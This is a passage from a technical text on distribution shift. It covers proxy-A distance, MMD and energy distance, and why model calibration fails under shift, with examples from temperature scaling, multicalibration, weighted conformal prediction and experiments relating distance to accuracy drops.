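A PAD above 0 may be due to noise. The classifier two-sample test, which *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses in detail, checks for this. Its null hypothesis is that source and target have the same distribution. If that is true, no classifier can beat chance on average, and a classifier's accuracy on n held-out inputs roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of an accuracy at least as high as the observed one.

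Significance depends on the number of held-out inputs as well as the size of the difference. An accuracy of 51% on 20,000 inputs has a p-value of about 0.002 but a PAD of only 0.04. An accuracy of 58% on 100 inputs gives a PAD of 0.32 and narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. In a test on synthetic data, Lu and colleagues got accuracies of 53.1% and 64.9% for two different shifts, equivalent to PADs of 0.12 and 0.60. Both had a p-value of 0.012. They computed the p-values by repeatedly shuffling the source and target labels, and 0.012 was the smallest value their number of shuffles allowed.

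Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. By that formula, detecting a PAD of 0.2 with 80% probability at the 5% level requires about 620 held-out cases, and a PAD of 0.04 requires about 15,500. Training cases do not count towards these totals, which is one reason *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes such tests as unsuitable for small data sets.

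*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) shows that, for a related test, a poor domain classifier reduces power but does not increase the rate of false alarms. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a significant result may reflect a benign shift.

The domain classifier's individual predictions also show where the two distributions differ. If the source and target samples are the same size and the classifier correctly gives an input a probability p of coming from the target, the ratio of target to source density at that input is p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.8 means the input is four times as common in the target as in the source. Shimodaira's weighting method requires these ratios.

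### Saturation

PAD reaches its maximum of 2 once a classifier can separate source from target perfectly, so moving the target farther away doesn't change it. In the straight-line example, a cut-off at 1 separates the source inputs from target inputs between 1 and 2 and from target inputs between 2 and 3, so both targets have a PAD of 2. The line's error is 1.16 on the first target and 4.16 on the second. For a target between 100 and 101, PAD would still be 2 and the error would be about 10,000.

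PADs for data with many features are often close to this ceiling. *SuperCM* (2025) reports PADs of 1.97 and 1.98 for image features from two pairs of collections in Office-31, a standard test set of photographs of office objects. A training method meant to bring the collections closer together lowered both to 1.92, so the domain classifier was still right 98% of the time. *PAS* (2026) compares clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches from the DomainNet collection, using features from four networks. Every pair scored between 1.64 and 1.86, which makes it hard to rank the shifts by size.

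### Energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy

Energy distance keeps growing after source and target have separated, because it takes account of how far apart the inputs are. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, give the definition

D = 2·E|s − t| − E|s − s′| − E|t − t′|,

where s and s′ are independent source inputs and t and t′ are independent target inputs. The first term is twice the average distance between a source and a target input, and the other two subtract the average distances within the source and within the target. The result is 0 only if the distributions are identical. The table applies it to the straight-line example, with PAD computed from the best cut-off.

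| Target inputs | PAD | Energy distance | Error of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 1 to 2 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.16 |
| 2 to 3 | 2.0 | 3.33 | 4.16 |

Energy distance ranks the four targets in the same order as the error, while PAD has two ties. The energy distance and error rankings match because the gap between the line and the curve happens to widen with distance from the source. If the true rule were a straight line, the energy distances would be unchanged, but the error would be 0 on all four targets.

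Energy distance also depends on units, so recording a length in centimetres instead of metres gives that column a hundred times the influence. *Moment Expansions of the Energy Distance* (Langmore, 2025) shows that when two distributions are already close, energy distance is more sensitive to differences in averages than to differences in spread and correlation.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between the source and target averages of any function in a chosen class of smooth functions. PAD's domain classifier looks for a yes-or-no rule that distinguishes the two samples, while MMD looks for a smooth score. No training is necessary, because the maximum has an exact formula in terms of a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two inputs are:

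MMD² = E k(s, s′) + E k(t, t′) − 2·E k(s, t).

Sejdinovic and colleagues proved that energy distance is a special case, equal to twice the squared MMD for a kernel built from ordinary distances.

The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which falls from 1 towards 0 as two inputs move apart. A bandwidth sets how quickly it falls. With a bandwidth of 1, the straight-line targets from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 have MMDs of 0.80 and 1.23. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the values are 0.66 and 0.68, so MMD has saturated almost as much as PAD.

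With a very wide bandwidth, MMD does little more than compare averages. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) tested a common default bandwidth, the median distance between inputs, on features from three audio networks. The test detected a shift in the average in all 20 trials. It detected a rotation of the data in only 1, 4 and 0 of 20 trials for the three networks, although the rotation was chosen to be about as large as the shift on another distance.

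*TRACE* (2026) shows that MMD can also bound error. Under covariate shift, a model's average loss changes by at most a constant times the MMD, provided that the loss, as a function of the input, belongs to the kernel's class of functions. Checking this condition requires knowing how the loss behaves where there are no labelled data. The condition fails for the straight line with a Gaussian kernel, because every function in that kernel's class is bounded and the line's squared error grows without limit.

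### The future supplies no inputs

All these measures require inputs from the target, which a forecaster doesn't have. By the time next year's inputs exist, much of the forecast period may have passed. A forecaster can use three substitutes, each with its own assumption.

The simplest approach is to measure distances between past periods. Lu and colleagues did this with recordings from self-driving cars, keeping the driving software the same. A domain classifier distinguished different weeks in one region with 53.3% accuracy, and different regions in the same week with 66.5% accuracy. These accuracies correspond to proxy-A distances of 0.13 and 0.66. The changes between weeks included more U-turns on the test routes, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary road changes.

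An operator could use 0.13 as a rough estimate of how much next week will differ from this one, assuming that future changes will resemble past ones in size and kind. The interval must also match, so a forecast five years ahead requires pairs of years that are five years apart, and few records contain many of those. An event without precedent in the records, such as a first pandemic, will not show up in any pair. Using the difference between regions to estimate change in the distant future also requires assuming that places differ in the same ways as periods do.

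A simulator can generate future inputs directly if it represents the relevant changes correctly. Lu and colleagues note that in driving simulators, replayed recordings cannot react once the car leaves its original path, and generated traffic does not always behave realistically. A domain classifier may also detect flaws in the simulation. Comparing a simulated future with a simulated present, instead of with real records, removes the effect of flaws common to both simulations. Comparing the simulated present with real records shows how large those flaws are. For climate, warm seasons can stand in for a warmer future, which assumes that a hot month today resembles an ordinary month later on.

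An analyst can also specify a scenario for the target. If a hospital expects its patients' ages to change as in shift A, the analyst can compute the PAD of 0.4 for age group from the stated shares alone. To include other inputs, the analyst can resample existing records to match the scenario, which assumes that the mix of patients within each age group will stay the same. Like weighting, resampling cannot supply inputs missing from the source.

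## Why in-sample calibration does not carry over

Proxy-A distance does not depend on the task model, so it cannot measure how a shift affects that model's predictions. The model's own probabilities might reflect this effect if, having matched observed frequencies on held-out cases, they also fell on harder cases.

Scores that are calibrated in-sample need not stay calibrated under new conditions. Calibration is an average over all the cases that share a score, so it can hide large differences between them.

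Suppose the cases to which a model gives confidence 0.8 belong to two groups. The model classifies 90% of group A and 50% of group B correctly. In the source, 75% of these cases belong to A, so the accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the model is calibrated at this confidence level. In the target, the same model has the same accuracy in each group, but only 25% of these cases belong to A. Its overall accuracy on them falls to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6, while its confidence stays at 0.8.

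A domain classifier that uses only the group would label A "source" and B "target". It would be wrong 25% of the time, which gives a PAD of 1.0. If the model had been right about 80% of each group, the PAD would be the same and the shift would do no harm. This is the covariance formula applied to the cases that share one score.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) report a real case much like this one in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. They estimated the probability that each of a language model's answers was correct. Among answers about computer security with estimates between 70% and 80%, the average estimate was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. Accuracy was 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% otherwise, but the average estimate was about 76% in both groups. These figures imply that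 the less accurate group made up about 39% of the answers. If its share rose to 75%, accuracy would fall to about 60%, but the average estimate would barely change.

### Three mechanisms

In the two-group example, the mix of groups changes among cases with the same score. An analyst can detect this risk in held-out source data by splitting the cases scored 0.8 by group, which gives accuracies of 90% and 50%. But the analyst has to think of the right split, and cannot learn from source data how the mix will change.

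Calibration can also fail because the target contains inputs outside the source's range. No held-out source case falls in that region, so even perfect in-sample calibration is no evidence that the model's probabilities are calibrated there.

Under concept shift, the predicted probabilities can become wrong even if the distribution of inputs stays the same. After the diabetes threshold changed in 1997, a model trained on earlier records would still give a patient with a fasting glucose of 130 a very low probability of a diagnosis, although the PAD between the old and new glucose readings could be 0. Label shift also makes the probabilities miscalibrated, but knowing the new prevalence is enough to correct them, as in the flu example.

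| Mechanism | What labelled source data reveal | What unlabelled target inputs reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting within a score | Groups with different accuracy, if someone checks the right ones | The new mix of groups |
| Inputs outside the source range | Nothing | Which inputs are new, but not the accuracy on them |
| Concept shift | Nothing | Nothing, if the inputs keep their distribution |

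All three can operate at once, for instance in hospitals, where the calibration of prediction models drifts over the years.

### Confidence far from the training data

Outside the range of the source data, a model's confidence depends on how that type of model extrapolates. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of tests, such as whether a patient is over 80, and gives the same probability to every case in the same leaf. Its thresholds lie between training values, so the outermost leaf extends without limit. If the last split on age is at 80 and the oldest training patient was 90, a patient of 105 gets the same probability as an otherwise identical patient of 81. Random forests and boosted trees usually combine many such trees, so their predictions also become constant beyond the data, like those of the nearest-neighbour model fitted to y = x².

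Many neural networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU classifier computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities proportional to their exponentials. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between scores. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such a network's confidence approaches 100% along almost any direction away from the data.

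1. The network divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.
2. An input that moves outwards in a straight line from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there.
3. Within that region, the gap between the highest score and each of the others grows in proportion to the distance travelled.
4. As the gaps grow, softmax gives the leading class a probability that approaches 1.

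The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Suppose a two-class model has a gap of 1.39 between its scores at the edge of the data, which gives a confidence of 0.80. If the gap grows by 1 per unit of distance, confidence rises to 0.988 three units out and 0.99999 ten units out, even though there are no training cases nearby.

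The theorem shows that the model's confidence far from the training data depends on the slope of the last linear region, not on the amount of evidence there. Near-certainty is still justified if the true log-odds also continue in a straight line. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from the training cases, approach equal probabilities for all classes. These predictions are more cautious, but they are calibrated only if the model does no better than chance at that distance.

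Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. A weaker version of the problem still appeared in experiments. A network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Extra training to keep confidence low on noise images cut average confidence on house numbers to 26%, but it was still 76% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are more like the training images.

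### Temperature scaling on corrupted data

The most common way to recalibrate a network is temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by one number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. The modeller chooses the T that maximizes the log-likelihood on held-out source cases. A T above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction without changing the predicted class.

Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, T, so it can do little about shift. In the two-group example, 0.8 is already correct on the source, so source data give no reason to change it. With labelled target cases, a T of about 3.4 would lower 0.8 to 0.6, but groups A and B would still share one score. Temperature scaling also doesn't remove the problem with ReLU networks. The gap between logits grows without limit, so even after it is divided by a constant, confidence still approaches 1, but at more distant inputs.

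*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of calibration methods under shift. It used the expected calibration error (ECE), which is computed by sorting cases into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. If every case in the two-group example has a confidence of 0.8, the ECE is 0 on the source and 0.2 on the target.

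The image tests used networks trained on CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, and applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities. The advertising test used 37 million online advertisements and replaced categorical features with random values at increasing rates. The table shows the ECE without recalibration, with temperature scaling, and for an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of 10 networks trained from different random starting points. Each cell gives the median over the shifted versions of the data, followed by the upper quartile.

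| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

On images, temperature scaling worked well when corruption was mild. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose steeply as corruption grew, but it was still better than no recalibration. For CIFAR-10, it cut the median ECE by about 60% and the upper quartile by less than 40%. On the ad data, it made calibration worse. The shift there comes from scrambling values and is closer to concept shift, because a scrambled value is less informative about clicks than the same value was in training.

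Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better in-sample calibration does not usually mean better calibration under shift. In their tests, ensembles did best on images, probably because networks that agree on familiar inputs often disagree on unfamiliar ones, which lowers the average confidence. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Making a single network wider did not have the same effect.

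### Larger pretrained image models

The networks in the 2019 study were overconfident even before the shift, and the shift made them more so. However, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image networks with three newer, extensively pretrained ones and found that the newer networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet test images. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with an ECE of 0.038 for an older, less accurate network.

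On ImageNet-V2, a later set of photographs collected by the original procedure, the expected calibration error of the newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The newer networks improved because their underconfidence on the source data partly offset their loss of accuracy, so the improvement is not evidence of robustness. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.85. If a shift lowers accuracy to 0.75 and leaves confidence unchanged, the model becomes perfectly calibrated by accident. Recalibrating it on source data beforehand would have raised its confidence to 0.85, and the same shift would then have left it overconfident by 0.10.

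Temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, another of the newer networks, by 0.018 and 0.034 under the two heaviest levels of corruption. On images of skin lesions, every network tested showed the older pattern of ECE rising with corruption. Hekler and colleagues suggest that the apparent robustness on ImageNet came from pretraining on large amounts of similar data, though they did not test this by varying the pretraining.

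Natural shifts are better evidence of what a model will meet in use than artificial corruption is. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks in which the shift came from sources such as new hospital scanners, staining procedures or camera locations. Fine-tuned versions of large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, both in-sample and under shift, and ensembles still improved calibration.

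For single models, the most effective recalibration method added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the calibration set. Adding about 10% of the set's size worked well. The method probably works because images without a right answer raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence everywhere. That would also explain why in-sample calibration got worse on several tasks. The method often made calibration worse in ensembles, for which Roschewitz and colleagues recommend ordinary temperature scaling of each member before averaging. A modeller who picks a recalibration method by its in-sample ECE will tend to reject the methods that work best under shift.

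Pretraining does not always keep a model calibrated under shift, even when the pretraining images come from the right field. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained on either satellite imagery or everyday photographs. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output. On clean satellite images, the two kinds of pretraining gave almost the same accuracy, with average expected calibration errors (ECE) of 0.034 and 0.038. The team then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or blur to the images. At the third of five cloud levels, average accuracy across all encoders fell from 84% to 34%, and the ECE of the satellite-pretrained encoders reached 0.400. With temperature scaling fitted on clean images, it was 0.403.

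The ranking of encoders by calibration on clean images barely predicted their ranking under cloud (rank correlation 0.07). Refusing to answer the least confident 10% of cases helps on clean images but had almost no benefit under heavy corruption. On such data, confidence therefore provides little information for methods that use it to estimate accuracy without labels. A Gaussian-process classifier, which represents its own uncertainty, roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

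These results don't contradict those of Roschewitz and colleagues, who fine-tuned whole models and compared them with models that had no pretraining. Lehmann and colleagues did not fine-tune the encoders, and their heaviest cloud covers the entire image, so no model could have stayed accurate, but the models' confidence should have dropped and it stayed high. Since 2019, pretraining has improved the starting point, but temperature scaling on source data is still unreliable under severe shift.

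### Language models

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that base language models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated on question-answering tasks when they answered directly. It measured a model's confidence by sampling many answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning and taking the share of the most common answer. Because their training text covers so much, language models might seem to be an exception to the rule that calibration does not carry over to new conditions.

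The proposed explanation for calibration is that miscalibration leaves an easy way to reduce training loss. If a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would reduce the loss, so training tends to remove the gap. This argument applies only to data like the training data, and Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that it requires each set of test questions to resemble a reasonably large part of the training text. The calibration they found is therefore still in-sample, even though the source distribution is enormous.

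Later training to follow instructions broke this calibration, and so did step-by-step reasoning before answering. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also identifies later training as the main source of miscalibration. In these cases the model has changed, so calibration can fail even if the data stay the same.

A shift towards harder questions also makes a model more overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a test with four levels of difficulty, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened as the questions got harder, because the models' stated confidence did not fall enough. Easy and hard questions here correspond to groups A and B.

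In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). It solved three of the eight to which it gave between 80% and 89%. The estimates were still somewhat useful for ranking, since a solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. Open problems are heavily selected for difficulty, because the easier ones have already been solved. However, the result cannot show how much of the gap between estimated and actual success is due to distribution shift, because the model may also be overconfident about familiar problems.

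Recalibration of language models works well when the calibration questions match the later ones. In *BAS* (2026), fitting a rising curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy on a set of factual questions typically reduced expected calibration error from 60–90% to a few per cent. Transfer to other questions is less reliable. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a learned correction that carried over fairly well between two sets of questions but less well to or from a third, which asks about more obscure subjects. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares two versions of one method under changes of language, type of mathematics and type of question. The version with strong in-sample calibration did worse than the other under all three changes, and worse than the model's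 raw probabilities on mathematics.

### Recalibration with weights and within groups

When target inputs are available, a modeller can recalibrate by weighting each source case by the density ratio. In the two-group example, A is a third as common in the target as in the source and B is three times as common, so their weights are 1/3 and 3. Suppose 100 source cases have a confidence of 0.8, with 75 from A and 25 from B. Their total weight is 100. The model is correct on an average of 67.5 of the A cases and 12.5 of the B cases, which have a combined weight of 67.5 × 1/3 + 12.5 × 3 = 60. The corrected score is therefore 0.6, which matches the model's accuracy on such cases in the target.

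The correction has the same limits as all density-ratio weighting, including the loss of precision. The 25 cases from B carry three quarters of the weight, so the estimate is only about as precise as one from 43 unweighted cases.

Multicalibration needs no target data. It requires a model to be calibrated within each of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. The usual algorithm finds the combination of group and score with the largest weighted gap between the score and the observed frequency, replaces the score for those cases with the observed frequency, and repeats until no large gap remains. In the example, it would raise the score for A to 0.9 and lower the score for B to 0.5.

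The table compares the results. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in each prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Score for A | Score for B | ECE on source | ECE on target | Brier score on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
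| Recalibration with density ratio | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Multicalibration | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

Multicalibration would also have worked for any other mix of A and B. Let f(x) be the model's score and w(x) the target-to-source density ratio. The average of y − f(x) over the target equals the average of w(x)(y − f(x)) over the source. If w is constant within each group, the source average splits into one term for A and one for B, and calibration within the groups makes both terms zero. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) includes a more general theorem, in which the guarantee carries over under covariate shift if the density ratio belongs to the class of functions used to define the groups.

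A forecaster can therefore use multicalibration without any inputs from the future, but has to guess which groups will grow or shrink. That guess can easily miss a group that matters. In the computer-security example, Fedorova and colleagues had already calibrated the predictor within each topic, but it still mixed answers with accuracies of 50.0% and 90.6%. Adding groups based on the written reasoning reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on held-out data from the same benchmarks. Each added group requires more labelled cases, and a forecaster cannot calibrate a group that has no source cases.

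Ordinary multicalibration fails under concept shift because when p(y|x) differs between target distributions, no single predictor is best for all of them. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) shows that the groups used for calibration would have to depend on outcomes as well as inputs.

### Conformal prediction with weights

Conformal prediction replaces a single probability with a range of outcomes that should contain the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The modeller sets aside some labelled cases, computes the size of the model's error on each, and finds the value that 90% of the errors do not exceed (with a small adjustment for sample size). The interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus that value. The guarantee holds for any model, but it assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case could equally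 well have appeared anywhere among the old ones.

For a straight line fitted to y = x² between 0 and 1, 90% of the errors are no larger than about 0.12. An interval of ±0.12 around the line's prediction therefore contains the true outcome for about 90% of new inputs between 0 and 1. For inputs between 1 and 2, the line's error is at least about 0.17, so the interval never contains the true outcome.

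*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extends the guarantee by weighting each old case by its density ratio. In the formula given in *JAWS* (2022), the new case also gets a weight, and because its error is unknown, the method treats that error as infinite. If the new input is common in the source, its weight has little effect on the interval. If the source never produces it, all the weight falls on the infinite error and the interval becomes unbounded. For target inputs spread between 0.5 and 1.5, the method would give an interval of ±0.12 for inputs below 1 and an infinite interval for inputs above 1.

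An infinite interval always contains the outcome, though it tells the reader nothing about it. But the modeller has to estimate the density ratio, and if the estimate is finite where the true ratio is infinite, the interval can be short and have no coverage guarantee. Coverage is also an average, like calibration. Intervals that cover 90% of target cases overall may cover far fewer in some groups, and overall coverage will fall below 90% if those groups later become more common.

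The standard weighted method assumes that p(y|x) stays the same. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) studies the case where p(y|x) changes too and combines weighted source cases with a sample from the target. The standard method also assumes that the target distribution is fixed in advance and does not depend on the training data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that this excludes feedback, as when a model's predictions determine which cases come next, and develops versions of the method for such settings.

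Under distribution shift, a guarantee can leave a language model answering far fewer questions, or none. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses a related method to set a confidence threshold below which a model declines to answer. When the threshold was set on one multiple-choice test and applied to another, one model answered 28.8% of the questions and two others answered none. The first model answered 69.5% when the threshold was set on the second test. Between two sets of open-ended questions, the method allowed no answers, even with density-ratio weights or labelled cases from the target set.

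## Controlled experiments: does a larger distance mean a larger drop?

The 2010 bound allows a large error when source and target are far apart but does not require one, so only experiments can show whether error grows with distance in practice. The usual design needs labelled data from both source and target. Researchers train a model on the source, measure the distance without using the target labels, and then use those labels to measure how much accuracy the model lost.

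### One shift, three sets of features

Ben-David and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in 2006, when they compared financial news with biomedical abstracts. They trained a part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, on 100 sentences of the news (about 2,500 words) and tested it on the abstracts. They varied only the features, using the original ones, the random projection, or the projection from structural correspondence learning, which is designed to match words with similar roles.

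Structural correspondence learning starts with "pivot" features that are common in both collections. It describes every other feature by how often that feature occurs with each pivot, then compresses the table of counts. An unfamiliar biomedical noun then gets features much like those of a financial noun that appears in similar contexts.

| Features | Training loss on source | PAD | Error on target |
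|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The random projection cut PAD by 88% and more than doubled the error, so a low distance alone guarantees nothing. (Ben-David and colleagues write that the random projection had a much lower error than the original features. Their own results table has the opposite, and the projection's high training loss agrees with the table.)

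Adding the source loss, as the bound does, only partly helps. The training loss plus half the PAD is 0.90 for the original features, 0.37 for the random projection and 0.18 for structural correspondence learning. This sum correctly ranks structural correspondence learning first, but it ranks the original features last, even though their error was less than half that of the random projection. The sum is only a rough version of the bound, because the loss is not an error rate. It also leaves out λ, which is probably large for the random projection because no tagger can do well with features that have lost the relevant information.

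### Distances between product reviews

Someone with a finished model, by contrast, usually has fixed features and needs to know which of several shifts will do more harm. The 2010 product-review experiments of Ben-David and colleagues are closer to this problem. The target was always clothing reviews, and the type of product in the training data varied. More distant sources led to higher error. This is encouraging, but there was only one target and at most four sources, and Ben-David and colleagues had judged λ negligible for this task.

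They also used the distance to decide how much weight to give the source data once some labelled target reviews were available. Training minimized a weighted average of source and target error, and they predicted the best weight by minimizing their bound. With a VC dimension of 1,601 and a divergence term of 0.715, the bound implies that anyone with more than 1,601/0.715² ≈ 3,130 labelled target reviews should ignore the source data, however plentiful. Halving the divergence would quadruple that threshold. The bound was far too loose to predict error rates, but the weights that minimized it gave low error in the experiments.

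Elsahar and Gallé tested the relation on a much larger scale in 2019. They collected English reviews from 23 domains: 21 Amazon product categories, the business-review site Yelp and the film site IMDB. They trained one model for each domain and tested it on each of the other 22, which gave 506 shifts.

Their method turns a distance into a forecast in three steps.

1. Take one trained model and several other domains for which labels exist. For each domain, record the distance from the source and the model's actual drop in accuracy.
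2. Fit a straight line from distance to drop.
3. Measure the distance to a new, unlabelled domain and read the predicted drop off the line.

They compared PAD with several alternatives. One was PAD computed on the last layer of the task model, and another was the fall in the model's average confidence from source to target, with or without temperature scaling. A third, reverse classification accuracy, involves training a second model on the target data, with the first model's predictions as labels, and testing it on the source. The baseline always predicted the average drop. The table gives the mean error of each method's forecasts in percentage points, with the largest error in brackets where the comparison matters most.

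| Basis of the forecast | Reviews | Part-of-speech tagging | Reviews with an irrelevant tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 5.20 (12.77) | 1.06 | 4.35 |
| PAD | 2.51 (8.16) | 1.24 | 4.35 |
| PAD on internal features | 2.15 (4.64) | 0.89 | 4.60 |
| Fall in confidence | 2.85 (8.86) | 0.89 | 2.88 |
| Fall in confidence, temperature-scaled | 2.67 (8.13) | 1.12 | 2.81 |
| Reverse classification accuracy | 2.88 (7.17) | 1.08 | 3.63 |

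On ordinary reviews, predictions from PAD had half the error of the average guess, and PAD on internal features did better still, especially in the worst case. This held even though most of the domains were already easy to tell apart, with PADs from roughly 1.3 to 2. Forecasts became acceptable with about three labelled domains.

The relation between distance and drop varied with the source domain, so the line has to be fitted separately for each model. A PAD of 1.6 could mean a small drop for a model trained on one kind of review and a larger drop for a model trained on another.

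Part-of-speech tagging gave a weaker result. Across 56 shifts between eight collections of English text, PAD predicted the drop less accurately than guessing the average drop. That guess was off by only about one point, so there was little variation to predict, and a line fitted to noisy data can easily do worse than a constant in that situation. Elsahar and Gallé's figures show that PAD, temperature-scaled confidence and reverse classification accuracy did not improve on the average for this task, although they describe all their measures as doing so.

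The last column comes from the experiment with source and target tags, which pushed every PAD to its maximum. A line fitted to points that all have the same distance can only predict their average drop, so PAD and the average guess tie exactly at 4.35. PAD on internal features did slightly worse than the average guess. The confidence measures lost little accuracy, since there was no reason for the tag to change the task model's predictions.

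A broader comparison supports PAD on ordinary text. *Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 measures over 130 shifts and three language tasks. The measures that best indicated the drop came from a group that includes PAD and MMD, when computed on features from modern language models. Simpler comparisons of word frequencies were also reliable.

### Harder targets

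Part of a drop in accuracy can be unrelated to distance, because some targets are harder than others for any model. Suppose a model trained on the source is correct on 90% of source cases and 70% of target cases, and a model trained on the target would be correct on 72% of target cases. Only 2 points of this 20-point drop come from training on the source instead of the target. The other 18 would remain even with training data from the target.

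*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) separates the two parts of the drop. Across pairs of text domains, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance, was better at predicting the loss relative to a model trained on the target (the 2 points in the example). The difference in difficulty was a strong predictor of the full drop (the 20 points). The correlation with distance was stronger where the shifts lowered performance more.

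A hospital that adopts a model will notice the 20-point drop. If the drop occurs because its patients are harder to diagnose, the distance between its data and the source data may give little warning. Studies also differ in which drop they report, so their correlations between distance and drop are not directly comparable.

### Large distances without large drops

Constructed shifts let researchers control the size of the change exactly. Kunte, Cornelis and colleagues (2023) did this in *Investigating the usage of Proxy-A-Distance as a measure of dataset shift detection*, using a quality test for new cars in which a model detects a low "booming" noise in the cabin. Half of the source recordings had the fault, and all came from one type of car. In the targets, the share of faulty recordings and the share from a second type of car each varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, which gave 121 combinations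 for each pair of car types.

PAD rose steadily as either share moved away from its source value, so it measured the size of the shift well, but it correlated only weakly with how well models transferred. One likely reason is that changing the share of faulty cars is label shift. If a model is equally accurate on faulty and healthy cars, its accuracy is the same for any mix of the two.

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, studied a model for detecting tumours in microscope images of tissue from real hospitals. The reference data came from three hospitals that used the same scanner, and the target data came from two others, each with a different scanner. All the data had equal numbers of tumour and normal images, so a change in tumour frequency can't explain a drop in performance.

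Both new hospitals were far from the reference by four measures. MMD and the Wasserstein distance (the average distance that points must move to turn one sample into the other) were about 25 times their normal variation within the reference data. A domain classifier's AUC was about twice its reference value, which puts it close to 1. Yet the model's own AUC for tumours fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the second. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the spread of the data, was larger at the hospital where the model improved, at about 270 times normal, than at the one where it failed, at about 130 times.

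Guan and Zhou repeated the measurements on 20 batches from each new hospital and got consistent results. But batches from the same hospital share a scanner and staining, so the study covers only two shifts. That is enough to show that distance can be misleading, but not to estimate how often it is. The model's predicted probabilities did differ between the two hospitals. At the first they clustered around 0.5, while at the second they clearly separated tumour images from normal ones.

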